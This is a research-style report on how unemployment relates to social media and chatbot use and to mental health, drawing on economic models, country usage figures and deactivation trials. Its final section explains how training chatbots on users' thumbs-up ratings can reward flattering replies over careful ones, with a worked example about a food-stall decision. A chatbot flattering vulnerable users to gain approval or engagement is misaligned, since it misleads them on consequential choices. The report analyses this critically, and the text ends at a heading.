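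Habit makes a similar difference in the economists' more detailed model. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day. Using an app less today also weakens the wish to use it tomorrow, and once this effect has fully built up, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day in the model, or 31% of use. If habit increased the effect of job loss in the same proportion, an initial extra hour a day would grow to a little over two. That is an extrapolation, because the experiment changed people's incentives and limits, not their jobs. The bonus results also suggest that much of a habit fades within weeks, so most of the extra use would probably disappear fairly soon after someone found work.

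In the formula, temptation adds g/(b − h) hours whatever the value of w, so losing a job does not by itself increase overuse. In practice it probably does, because a job also forces people to stop at certain times. A cashier whose shift starts at eight has to put the phone away by then, and losing the job removes that limit.

Individuals differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The paper also cautions that overuse does not prove that social media makes people worse off overall. It values the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than most estimates of what people gain from the platforms. The bonus improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard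 deviations, a small effect that came mainly from better concentration. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

As in the two-selves model, watch time alone cannot show whether a product has become more enjoyable (a higher a) or merely harder to put down (a higher g). Allcott and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by asking whether people choosing in advance would allow themselves more of a feature or less.

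### From American gamers to phone users in poor countries

All the main estimates are American, and the products have changed since they were made. The time diaries end in 2017, before short video took off, and they count YouTube as television. The elasticity for short-video feeds could therefore be closer to that of games (about 2.4) or television (about 1.2). The diaries also record mainly people's primary activity, so they miss a lot of scrolling during meals or on the bus. The 2020 experiment did include YouTube, but according to the policy paper, short video has grown dramatically since then and may be among the most engaging features of social media. If so, the 31% may be too low for today's feeds. It could also be too high, because the participants were volunteers and the surveys led them step by step through setting limits.

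Money matters more in a poor country. American households with someone aged 21 to 55 spent an average of $464 a year on computers, games and accessories in the period Aguiar and colleagues studied. A phone feed needs no console, but many users pay for data by the megabyte. If c is the value of whatever else that money could buy, then ignoring temptation and habit,

t = (a − w − c)/b

Losing a job lowers w but raises c, because money matters more to someone who has lost their income. If b = 1, w falls by 2 and c rises by 0.5, use rises by 1.5 hours instead of 2. If c rises by more than w falls, people without work will use the product less than they did when employed. Free Wi-Fi or a cheap night-time data bundle would restore most of the effect of free time.

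People who work less still need a way to pay for food and rent. The published study assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to young men when they work less, as it might be if family or savings make up for lost pay. This is plausible for many Americans, since the 2018 draft reports that 67% of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2012–2015, compared with 37% of those with jobs. For people who live hand to mouth, the draft's estimate of the fall in working hours is about half as large, at 1.5% instead of 3.1%. The World Bank's findings for Nigeria suggest that the openly unemployed in very poor countries often have relatives who can feed them, so the assumption may fit them better than it fits poorer people who get by on informal work.

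The American study's leisure Engel curve applies better to countries with mass unemployment than its estimate of lost working hours does. The estimate assumes that young men could have worked more if they had wanted to, which is often untrue where jobs are scarce. Aguiar and colleagues point out that the Engel curve holds whether people choose their hours or cannot find work, as long as they divide their free time according to what they enjoy. A young man in Durban who can't find a job may well give a growing share of his day to his phone for the same reason as one in Ohio who turned a job down.

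## How much people use these products where jobs are scarce

People in several countries with too few good jobs report far more time on social media than Americans or Japanese do, but the hours don't follow official unemployment rates. The hours in the table come from Manila Bulletin's *The world can't log off* (2026), which reports a ranking of 68 countries by the website PlayersTime. Unemployment rates marked "about" are rounded 2025 figures.

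| Country | Social media per day | Official unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5 h 10 min | about 5% |
| Philippines | 4 h 50 min | about 4% |
| Brazil | 4 h 9 min | about 6% |
| Nigeria | 4 h 9 min | 4.3% (2024) |
| South Africa | 4 h 2 min | 33.7% |
| United States | 2 h 52 min | about 4% |
| Japan | 1 h 6 min | about 2.5% |

South Africa's unemployment rate is more than five times as high as any other in the table, yet South Africans report less time than Kenyans, Filipinos, Brazilians or Nigerians. *Social media use and wellbeing in the Middle East and North Africa* (Burger, Greyling and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, found that social media users in the region, where youth unemployment is the highest in the world, averaged about three hours a day in 2024.

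### Where the figure of 5 h 10 min comes from

PlayersTime combined data from Statista, Similarweb (which tracks phone use) and DataReportal. DataReportal gets its figures for time spent from GWI, a market research company that surveys internet users aged 16 and over in 54 economies, so the hours for each country most likely come from GWI.

GWI's earlier figures for Kenya were much lower. Capital Business' *Kenya tops global rankings for social media usage* (2024) gave 3 h 43 min, and Kenyans.co.ke's *Kenya Leads the World in Time Spent on Social Media in 2025* (2025) gave about four hours. In the second story, the often-repeated 4 h 19 min comes from a social media user's comment, not from GWI. Kenya's president, William Ruto, was still citing "four hours and a few minutes" in July 2026, according to The Star's *Kenyans spend over four hours on social media daily, ranks top globally-Ruto*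 (2026).

Much of the jump to 5 h 10 min probably comes from a change in what GWI counts. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* reports that online adults spend a little over an hour a day on social networks such as Facebook and X, but 2 h 39 min a day (18 h 36 min a week) when video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok are included. Kemp (2025), in *Digital 2026 Global Overview Report*, warns against comparing editions because some data suppliers have changed their methods.

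| | Reported in 2024 | Newer figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3 h 43 min | 5 h 10 min | +1 h 27 min |
| Philippines | 3 h 33 min | 4 h 50 min | +1 h 17 min |
| Nigeria | 3 h 23 min | 4 h 9 min | +46 min |
| Brazil | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 9 min | +35 min |
| South Africa | 3 h 37 min | 4 h 2 min | +25 min |
| World | 2 h 23 min | 2 h 39 min | +16 min |

Kenyans.co.ke's *Digital 2024 Report* notes that the older survey also stopped at age 64. Adding older people should have lowered the averages, so it can't explain the rise. Counting more video could explain it, and would raise the figure most where people watch the most video. The Philippines fits this explanation. Meltwater's *Philippines Digital 2026 Report* gives a Filipino average of just over 84 hours a month (about 2 h 46 min a day), compared with 34 hours worldwide (about 1 h 7 min a day). The world figure matches GWI's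 measure without the video platforms. If the Filipino figure also leaves them out, Filipinos spend about two hours of their 4 h 50 min on video.

Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The World Economic Forum's *Which countries spend the most time on social media?* (2022) ranked Nigeria first in the world, at 4 h 7 min a day. Nigeria's figure fell to 3 h 23 min two years later and is now 4 h 9 min, but Nigerians' habits probably didn't change that much. American estimates also differ by half an hour. A survey by S&P Global (2025) found 2.4 hours a day, down from 2.7 in 2023.

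Average time on social media is 19 h 18 min a week worldwide and 26 h 18 min in Türkiye, or about 2 h 45 min and 3 h 45 min a day. These figures are from the newest edition of the DataReportal series (October 2026), as reported in Güneş's *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026).

### Other explanations for the ranking

Age may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Half of Kenya's population is under 20, and young people everywhere use feeds more than older people do. But online women aged 16 to 24 average 25 h 45 min a week worldwide, or 3 h 41 min a day. If every internet user in Kenya spent that much time, the country's average would still be about an hour and a half below 5 h 10 min.

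More importantly, the surveys leave out people who are offline. In early 2025, 48% of Kenyans used the internet and social media reached about 47% of adults, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) for Kenya. If those adults spent 5 h 10 min a day and the rest none, the average for all Kenyan adults would be about 2 h 25 min. That is less than the American figure, which leaves out a much smaller share of the population.

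Online surveys also tend to reach a particular kind of internet user. The Reuters Institute's *Country and market data* (2026) describes its online samples in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as representative of younger English-speakers, not the national population. The survey method can greatly change the results. GeoPoll, a polling company, questioned 3,945 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda through their phones' web browsers in July 2025, and about 36% reported more than six hours of social media a day, according to The Star (2025). Yet among Kenyans in general, only 31% use social media daily and 36% stream video daily, compared with 51% each for radio and television, according to Khusoko (2026).

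People may spend much of this time on things other than watching a feed. When GWI asked social media users for their main reasons for using it, 50% chose keeping in touch with friends and family, 40% filling spare time and 35% reading news. In Kenya, WhatsApp is a key channel for political news and rumours, according to the Reuters Institute. A trader who takes orders on WhatsApp may count those hours as social media use, and a country average combines them with hours spent watching videos for entertainment.

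People are also poor at estimating their own hours. Phone logs avoid this problem, and they suggest that five hours is at least possible. Similarweb's logs for August 2025 show the following averages for users of each Android app outside China:

| App | Minutes per day |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 97 |
| YouTube | 85 |
| Instagram | 73 |
| Facebook | 67 |
| WhatsApp | 59 |

Someone who used all five apps for the average time would spend 6 hours 21 minutes on them. Few people do that, and the volunteers who let a company track their phones may not be typical. The worldwide averages also can't confirm the Kenyan figure.

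A lack of work could still matter in ways the official unemployment rate misses, because the one-hour rule counts many idle people as employed. A shortage of affordable things to do would also raise use among students and people with jobs. In another chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), the share of adolescents who browse social media for five or more hours a day was highest in Latin America (24.2%), followed by the Middle East and North Africa (20.2%). Most adolescents are not looking for work, so something besides their own unemployment must explain these high shares.

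### Who the heavy users are

In the Middle East and North Africa, richer and better-educated people are more likely to be heavy users of social media, which suggests that joblessness and poverty are not the main causes of heavy use. Burger and colleagues used the Arab Barometer, which surveys nationally representative samples and asks people how many hours they spend on social media on a typical day. In 2023–2024, heavy users (above five hours) typically made up 20% to 40% of adults, with a low of about 15% in Morocco and a high of about 45% in Lebanon. The share had roughly doubled since 2018–2019 in both Lebanon and Iraq, where it had been 22% and 12%, respectively.

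Heavy use was most common among people born from 1997 to 2012 (38%) and people who had never married (34%). Men were more likely than women to be heavy users. Young adults in the region are better educated than their parents and more often single, so age may explain part of the link between education and heavy use.

Limited access also explains part of the pattern, because only 66% of people in serious financial difficulty and 40% of those with no more than elementary schooling used social media at all. The pattern could be quite different among people with cheap, reliable internet.

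The finding also doesn't rule out heavy use among unemployed people, because many of them, as in Nigeria, have families who can support them. An unemployed 25-year-old graduate living with well-off parents in Beirut would count as young, single, educated and affluent. The Arab Barometer records employment status, so researchers could check directly how much such people use social media. But the evidence makes it unlikely that the heaviest users are mainly the poorest people without work.

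### What young people without work do all day

Time diaries give more direct evidence of use, but the detailed ones are American. *How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) uses diaries from 2021–2024 to compare 16-to-24-year-olds who neither work nor study (NEETs) with everyone else that age.

| Hours per day | NEET | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Games | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Other leisure and socializing | 2.5 | 1.6 |
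| Housework, errands and care | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Work and education | 0.3 | 4.9 |

NEETs spent 4.6 fewer hours a day on work and study than their peers. About half of that time went to leisure and a quarter to housework, errands and care. They spent 78% more time gaming than their peers, 44% more watching television and 56% more on leisure overall. Games therefore took up a larger share of their leisure, as Aguiar and colleagues' estimates would predict, but the effect was smaller than predicted. This may be because O'Rourke's figures include women and define leisure more narrowly.

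NEET men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day and NEET women had 5.5, with gaming accounting for most of the gap. Women spent 3.5 hours a day on housework, errands and care, compared with 1.9 for men. Including time spent watching a child while doing something else, the totals were 5.7 hours for women and 2.6 for men.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Are 'Disconnected' Young Adults Spending Their Time?* (2026) found more care, housework and job search among 18-to-24-year-olds out of work and school than among their peers, but similar leisure. Its economists, Rodgers and Kassens, conclude that these young people are constrained rather than inactive. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Rourke, because they mostly compare how likely people are to do something on a given day. Nearly everyone has some leisure every day, so the likelihood can stay the same while the hours rise by half.

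Neither analysis measures time on social media feeds separately. In the diaries, scrolling would mostly fall under "other leisure", and texting counts as a phone call. The 0.9 extra hours of other leisure are therefore only a rough guide to how much more NEETs use feeds. It is less reliable still for young people in Kenya or South Africa, because they pay more for data relative to their income and are less likely to have a television or games console at home.

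### Data prices and shared phones

Mobile data can be too expensive for people without an income. In the Central African Republic, the cheapest regular mobile data plan costs 26.7% of a typical monthly income, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Kemp, and only 12% of people are online. Many people in such places depend on free public Wi-Fi. Internet access is much more common elsewhere, reaching 83.8% of the population in the Philippines and, according to Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent*, 79.6% in South Africa, where 13.3 million people are still offline.

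High data prices lower the average hours per user because people who pay by the megabyte watch less video, but they also raise it by keeping the poorest people offline and so out of the survey. The people who remain are richer and can afford to watch for hours. A cut in data prices could therefore raise total use while lowering the average per user, if the new users were light users.

Shared phones limit use too, since only one family member can use the phone at a time. In India, 86.3% of households have an internet connection but only about 70% of people aged 15 and over are online, so many people have a connection at home that they do not use or that somebody else controls. Sharing also distorts phone logs, which would record a family's combined use as that of one very heavy user.

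Women have less internet access than men in many countries. Worldwide, 70.7% of women and 75.7% of men are online. In Kenya, women hold 40% of social media accounts and make up 36% of the adult TikTok audience. In many poor countries, most young people not in employment, education or training (NEETs) are women, so feeds probably reach a smaller share of this group than of young people in general.

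### Chatbots

Estimates of chatbot use in poorer countries disagree even more. Whitehead (2026) pointed out in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* that in August 2026 one report put Kenya's rate of AI use at 97.5%, the highest in the world, while another put it at 8.7%. The higher figure is the share of internet users aged 16 and over who had used at least one AI tool in the past month, according to Whitehead and Capital FM's *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* (2026). If 48% of Kenyans are online, 97.5% of them would be about 47% of the population. That is still more than five times 8.7%, so the two reports must also differ in whom they reached or in what they count as using AI.

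TRT Haber's *Türkiye’de sosyal medya kullanımı haftada 26 saati geçti* reports that 3.24 billion people worldwide use AI tools each month, citing the October 2026 DataReportal edition. A year earlier, Kemp reported only that the total was above one billion. Some of that growth may come from better counting.

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Meta has built its chatbot, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, so in countries where nearly everyone online has WhatsApp, people can try a chatbot without installing or paying for anything. Reframed reports that Microsoft attributes low AI use in poorer countries to unreliable electricity, patchy connections and a lack of digital skills, though it adds that this explanation fits South Africa poorly because internet access there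 is above the world average.

All of these figures count users or messages, so they can't show whether chatbots fill much of the day for people without work. In a user count, someone who asks Meta AI one question a month counts the same as someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night. But text chats use far less data than video, so high data prices should limit chatbot use less than they limit the use of feeds.

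## Unemployment, social media and mental health

Unemployment made people unhappy long before smartphones existed, so someone who is out of work, feels low and spends hours on TikTok may feel low mainly because they have no job. To tell how much the apps contribute, we need to know how much harm unemployment does by itself and whether people feel better when they use social media less.

### Marienthal and what work provides

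Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the classic study of mass unemployment in 1933. It is about Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, shut down during the Great Depression. Despite all their free time, the villagers did less than before, and even borrowed fewer books from the library. The study called this free time a "tragic gift", according to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023).

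Jahoda later built a theory on these findings. People work for pay, but a job also gives them five things that they seldom mention as reasons for having one:

- **Time structure:** fixed hours that organize the day and the week.
- **Social contact:** regular dealings with people outside the family.
- **Collective purpose:** a sense of being useful to others.
- **Status:** respect from other people.
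- **Activity:** outside goals that get a person moving.

Jahoda thought that people need all five and that only a job reliably provides enough of them. Hobbies and voluntary work help, but rarely replace it. As a result, she remarked, unemployed people "do not enjoy their 'leisure'" (quoted in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, a study of a large German survey). In the stopping model, people scroll until the best alternative is worth more. Losing a job may lower the value of the alternatives because no shift is waiting, and also because people enjoy the remaining alternatives less.

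### How much unemployment harms mental health

*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by 0.51 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people.

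Part of that gap could arise because distressed people lose jobs more easily or take longer to find new ones. Paul and Moser found that this happens, but that the effect is weak. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) reports that symptoms rose by an average of 0.19 standard deviations in studies that followed the same people into unemployment. That is a safer estimate of the effect of losing a job, but it is probably too low for people who stay unemployed for years, since the paper's own analysis of 29 studies from rich countries found that longer unemployment does more harm.

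The evidence mostly doesn't show that unemployment hurts people less where it is common, although they might feel less shame about lacking a job when many of their neighbours lack one too. Paul and Moser found a larger effect in poorer countries, in more unequal ones and in those with weak unemployment protection. Picchio and Ubaldi's *Unemployment and Health*, which drew on 65 articles, found that the damage to health increases with the unemployment rate. An older analysis of 104 studies, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), found that the unemployment rate made no difference. Few of the underlying studies come from countries as poor as Kenya or with as much unemployment as South Africa, but there is little reason to expect the harm to be smaller there.

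### What a feed can replace

Paul and colleagues tested Jahoda's theory on 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The first column of figures in the table shows how much less of each benefit unemployed people had than employed people, in standard deviations. The second shows how strongly each benefit is associated with better mental health when the other five are held constant. Multiplying the two roughly estimates how much each lack might add to unemployed people's distress.

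| Benefit of a job | Shortfall among the unemployed | Link with mental health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.73 | 0.195 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.126 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.160 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.026 | 0.01 |

The products add up to about 0.45, close to Paul and Moser's 0.51. This arithmetic is rough, because the two columns come from partly different studies and correlation need not mean causation.

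A feed can most easily supply contact and something to do, the two benefits at the bottom of the table, but it supplies less of both than a job does. Watching a friend's videos is limited contact, though a chatbot does reply. A feed also gives users no goals, which Jahoda thought people need if they are to be active. Feeds do little for time structure, and may weaken it, because they are available at any hour. The few people who earn money through the apps may also gain respect and a sense of purpose, but most users only watch.

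A feed could therefore make an unemployed person's afternoon more pleasant without relieving most of what makes unemployment painful. The low figure for social contact may understate its value, though, because contact overlaps with purpose and status. When researchers look at contact alone, its link with mental health is nearly as strong as that of time structure. Paul and colleagues also left out discouraged job-seekers.

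### Trials in which people quit

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomized experiments on Americans before the 2020 election. The experiments compared people who deactivated their Facebook or Instagram account for six weeks with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The improvement seemed to come from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram, but these comparisons were exploratory.

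Both effects are very small. The Facebook result is about a third of the harm from becoming unemployed (0.19) and about an eighth of the gap between unemployed and employed people (0.51). Programmes that help unemployed people cope, such as those in Paul and Moser's analysis, reduced distress by 0.35. However, the control group had also left the app for a week, and people who gave up one app could spend the time on another. Giving up all feeds might have a larger effect.

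The closest thing to a trial in a country with mass unemployment comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where youth unemployment is high. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 556 Facebook users, recruited through advertisements, either to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019 or to carry on as usual. Those who deactivated reported somewhat better well-being, though the researchers call the improvement only "suggestive". They also knew less about the news and had less favourable views of other ethnic groups.

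The week of the trial included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when discussion of the war intensifies, so Facebook may have been more upsetting than usual. The researchers also picked people who followed news or political pages and hardly used Twitter or Reddit. The trial suggests that the American result may carry over to a poorer country, but it doesn't show whether people without jobs gained more or less than others.

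Smaller trials have found larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, covers 35 randomized studies, with 7,160 participants, of limiting social media use for at least a day. Most lasted one to three weeks and recruited college-age people.

| Outcome | Average improvement (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.36 | 0.10 to 0.63 |
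| Depressive symptoms | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Anxiety | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Stress | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

The average improvement in depressive symptoms across these studies (0.22) is more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook in the American experiment (0.06). The studies averaged about 200 participants each, and their results differed widely. Small studies are more likely to be published when they find a clear benefit. Participants also know whether they have cut back, and many expect to feel better as a result. The true average effect is therefore probably below 0.22, though it may well be above 0.06 for people who cut back on all their apps.

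The meta-analysis also found that anxiety fell more in studies whose participants had used social media more at the start, and that depressive symptoms fell more in longer studies. If unemployed people use social media more than others, they may benefit more from cutting back. The meta-analysis estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, but this estimate deserves little weight because it extends results from students over a few weeks to all social media users.

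These trials also take a few people off an app while their friends stay on it. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many young people would want a significant sum to give up Instagram or TikTok on their own, yet would pay to have the platforms removed from their whole community. Someone who leaves alone loses touch with people who are still there, and that loss may be greater for someone who no longer has colleagues. The trials may therefore understate what people would gain if everyone used the apps less.

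### Asking people to cut down

Telling people to use social media less doesn't seem to work. In a 2018 American study, students who limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes each per day became less lonely. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies in which researchers at Carleton University in Canada tried to repeat this result.

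The first three studies covered 644 iPhone users under 30, including some who were not students. They had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and the researchers asked some of them to keep to a limit, generally 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% kept to 30 minutes a day in at least one week. A fourth study, of 229 people, raised the limit to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half of those asked to cut back did not meet the target on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. Well-being was no better in the groups with limits than in the control groups in any of the four studies.

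These studies can't show whether using social media much less would help, because hardly anyone cut back that much. They do show that asking people to cut back does little to reduce their use. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, by contrast, both payments and self-set limits in an app reduced use. A job centre that hands out leaflets about screen time should therefore expect little reduction in use.

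### A trial in 23 countries

A much larger experiment should soon show whether the effects differ between rich and poor countries. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, describe a plan to have people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in all. The study will measure well-being, knowledge of the news, exposure to online hostility and attitudes to other groups. *Nature* accepted the plan in advance, so publication doesn't depend on whether the results are striking.

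The researchers ran pilots with 894 people in three countries and planned to collect the main data throughout 2026. They have withheld the pilot results so that academics and the public can predict the outcome first. They will compare countries by income, inequality and level of democracy, but unemployment is not among their main comparisons. Because the data will be public, others could add national unemployment rates. If the surveys record who has a job, comparing unemployed participants with employed ones would be more informative.

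### Heavy use without a fall in happiness

Until those results arrive, most evidence from outside rich countries comes from surveys, which show who is unhappy but not why. The World Happiness Report finds that young people's well-being has fallen, both in absolute terms and relative to older adults, only in western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a group. In 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 rate their lives higher than people that age did in 2006–2010. Social media use is just as common among young people in many of these countries. In Latin America, about 90% of people under 25 used it in 2022, yet their life ratings had risen.

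The link between use and happiness also differs by region. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, girls in western Europe who spent more than seven hours a day on social media rated their lives almost a point lower, out of 10, than those who spent less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere. For boys, it was nearly half a point in western Europe and almost zero in the other regions. These findings are not about unemployed people, but they are a reason not to assume that American results hold everywhere.

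Going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction about six times as large as that associated with going from high to low social media use. School gives teenagers much of what Jahoda thought a job gives adults, including regular hours and contact with others. Young people who neither work nor study get these benefits from neither source. If the pattern holds for them, a training place or a job might do far more for their happiness than a time limit on their phones.

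### Messaging and algorithmic feeds in Latin America

Helliwell and colleagues use Latin American surveys to compare platforms mainly for social connection, such as WhatsApp and Facebook, with platforms mainly for content that an algorithm selects, such as X, Instagram and TikTok. In a 2021 survey of about 31,000 Mexicans, people who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives. Frequent users of X, Instagram and TikTok had more negative emotions and more mental health problems.

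A survey of about 35,000 people in 17 countries found a weaker version of the same split. Using more of the social platforms was associated with higher life satisfaction, and using more of the algorithmic ones usually was too, but less strongly. The link was significantly stronger for the social platforms in five countries and for the algorithmic ones in none. On a scale comparable across the two surveys, the difference between the two types was 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations.

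The difference fits the worry about engagement optimization, but it is hard to interpret because Facebook is grouped with WhatsApp even though its feed also uses a recommender system. The comparison therefore doesn't separate products with ranked feeds from those without them. It may instead separate apps for keeping up with people one knows from apps for watching strangers. The apps' users may also differ. People with jobs and many friends have more reason to be on WhatsApp all day, and neither analysis lists employment among its controls.

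### The Middle East and North Africa

The region with the world's highest youth unemployment also has many heavy users of social media, and its young people rate their lives no lower than they used to. But negative emotions have become more common among them, with one of the largest increases of any region. Life ratings and daily moods can move in different directions, so the steady ratings don't prove that heavy use is harmless. Many other things have also changed in these countries since 2006.

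Comparisons between individuals are less encouraging. The table shows Burger and colleagues' findings from the Arab Barometer. The adjusted gaps account for differences in age group, sex, education, marital status, employment, income, religion and country.

| Share of people who... | Heavy users | Everyone else | Adjusted gap | Adjusted gap between unemployed and employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt depressed often or most of the time | 34.5% | 28.1% | 7.5 points | Less than 3.8 points |
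| Felt stressed often or most of the time | 39.1% | 33.8% | 6.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Think their lives are worse than their parents' | 36.1% | 31.6% | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |

Heavy social media use is associated with depression more strongly than unemployment is, and with stress about as strongly. People who use social media for less than five hours a day feel about as stressed and depressed as people who don't use it at all. The answers about depression and stress date from 2018–2019, before short video was as widespread as it is now.

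What people do on the apps matters too. Among heavy users, those who follow influencers were about 6 percentage points more likely than those who don't to say their lives are worse than their parents'. People who use social media only for private messages compared their lives with their parents' much more favourably. Burger and colleagues suggest that feeds raise people's standards by showing them wealth and success they can't reach. This could be especially painful for a graduate who can't find work.

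### Whether unemployment changes the effect

The same feed could hurt people without jobs either more or less than it hurts others. They have fewer good alternatives, so taking the feed away may leave them bored and even lonelier. But they also have more time to overuse it and more reason to feel bad when they see other people's promotions and holidays. None of the trials above was designed to compare them with people who have jobs. Burger and colleagues found that the gap in well-being between heavy users and others was similar across gender, income and education levels, but they don't say whether they checked employment.

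Lee and Lee (2026), in *Can All Social Support be Beneficial*, tested the question more directly with a December 2023 survey of 2,380 Americans aged 18 to 39. They measured depression and anxiety with a four-question test scored from 0 to 12, where higher scores are worse. Unemployed people scored 0.56 points higher than full-time workers. They then divided people by whether they belonged to online groups, such as those on Facebook, Discord or Reddit, and by what they mainly used the groups for. The gap between unemployed people and full-time workers was 1.35 points wider among those who used the groups mainly for social purposes, such as keeping up with friends and family, than among those who didn't belong to any.

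Lee and Lee suggest that social workers might advise young adults with insecure jobs to limit their use. The survey doesn't justify that advice. It was conducted at one point in time, so unemployed people who already felt worst may have turned to online groups for company. It covered groups, not feeds or hours of use. Its finding also fits poorly with the Latin American one, in which platforms for social connection looked better than the rest.

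Evidence on poverty suggests that social media may do more harm to unemployed people, though it concerns teenagers. According to the World Happiness Report, addiction-like use of social media was associated with lower well-being across 43 countries, and the association was stronger among adolescents from poorer families. Unemployed people also tend to have little money, but an unemployed 30-year-old lacks the routine that school usually gives a poor teenager.

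### When low mood comes first

Unhappiness may also lead people to use social media more, for example to distract themselves or to make up for a lack of friends. Helliwell and colleagues suspect that unhappiness and social media use increase each other. If so, comparisons of heavy and light users overstate the harm that social media does.

Unemployment makes it harder to tell whether social media harms mental health. Gedikli and colleagues found preliminary evidence that poor well-being leads to unemployment as well as the other way round. Depression may therefore cause someone to lose a job, struggle to find another and spend the day on a phone. A survey would then show that unemployed heavy users are especially unhappy even if social media did them no harm.

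One European analysis in the World Happiness Report uses data on internet speed to try to separate the effect of internet use on mood from the effect of mood on internet use. People with faster local internet tend to use it more, and their mood does not affect its speed. The analysis uses only the differences in use that speed explains, which leaves out use that results from feeling low. If low mood were the main reason for the link between internet use and unhappiness, this should make the apparent harm smaller. Instead, internet use appeared significantly harmful, which an ordinary comparison had not shown, and most harmful for people born from 1997 on. The method only works if faster internet has no other connection with happiness, which is doubtful because places with fast internet differ from others in many ways. The study also covers all internet use in 30 mostly rich countries, not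 just social media.

The trials also help estimate how much of the survey gap could be harm from the apps. In the Arab Barometer, the adjusted gap of 7.5 points in depression equals about 0.21 standard deviations, if answers follow a bell curve. In the 2026 meta-analysis, cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to account for the whole gap. The improvement of 0.060 from leaving Facebook would account for less than a third of it, and low mood that came before the heavy use could explain much of the rest.

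## Chatbots, company and dependence

A chatbot, unlike a video feed, can answer someone who has spoken to nobody all day. That could comfort people who have lost the company of colleagues. It could also leave them seeing even fewer people, especially if its developer has tuned the chatbot to keep them talking.

### How companies tune chatbots

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that can already produce text and train it on ideal replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to a prompt, software scores the replies on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

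AI companies have usually paid people to rate replies. Ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, cost nothing, and training on them can also increase use of the product, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The weights matter for chatbots as they do for feeds. Suppose an unemployed user asks whether to spend their savings on a food stall. One reply works through the likely costs, and another praises the idea. Each reply's score is its quality rating plus the weight on thumbs-ups times its chance of getting one. The numbers are invented.

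| | Quality | Chance of thumbs-up | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the costs | 0.8 | 40% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Praises the idea | 0.5 | 90% | 0.95 | 1.40 |

If the thumbs-up has a weight above 0.6, training favors the flattering reply, even though its quality rating is lower. A company that wanted people to use its chatbot more could replace the thumbs-up with the chance that the user sends another message or returns the next day. Flattery might well score highly on those measures too.

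Even when usage isn't a training signal, it can shape a chatbot if the company keeps whichever version people use more. Before launching a new version, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and how they use it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

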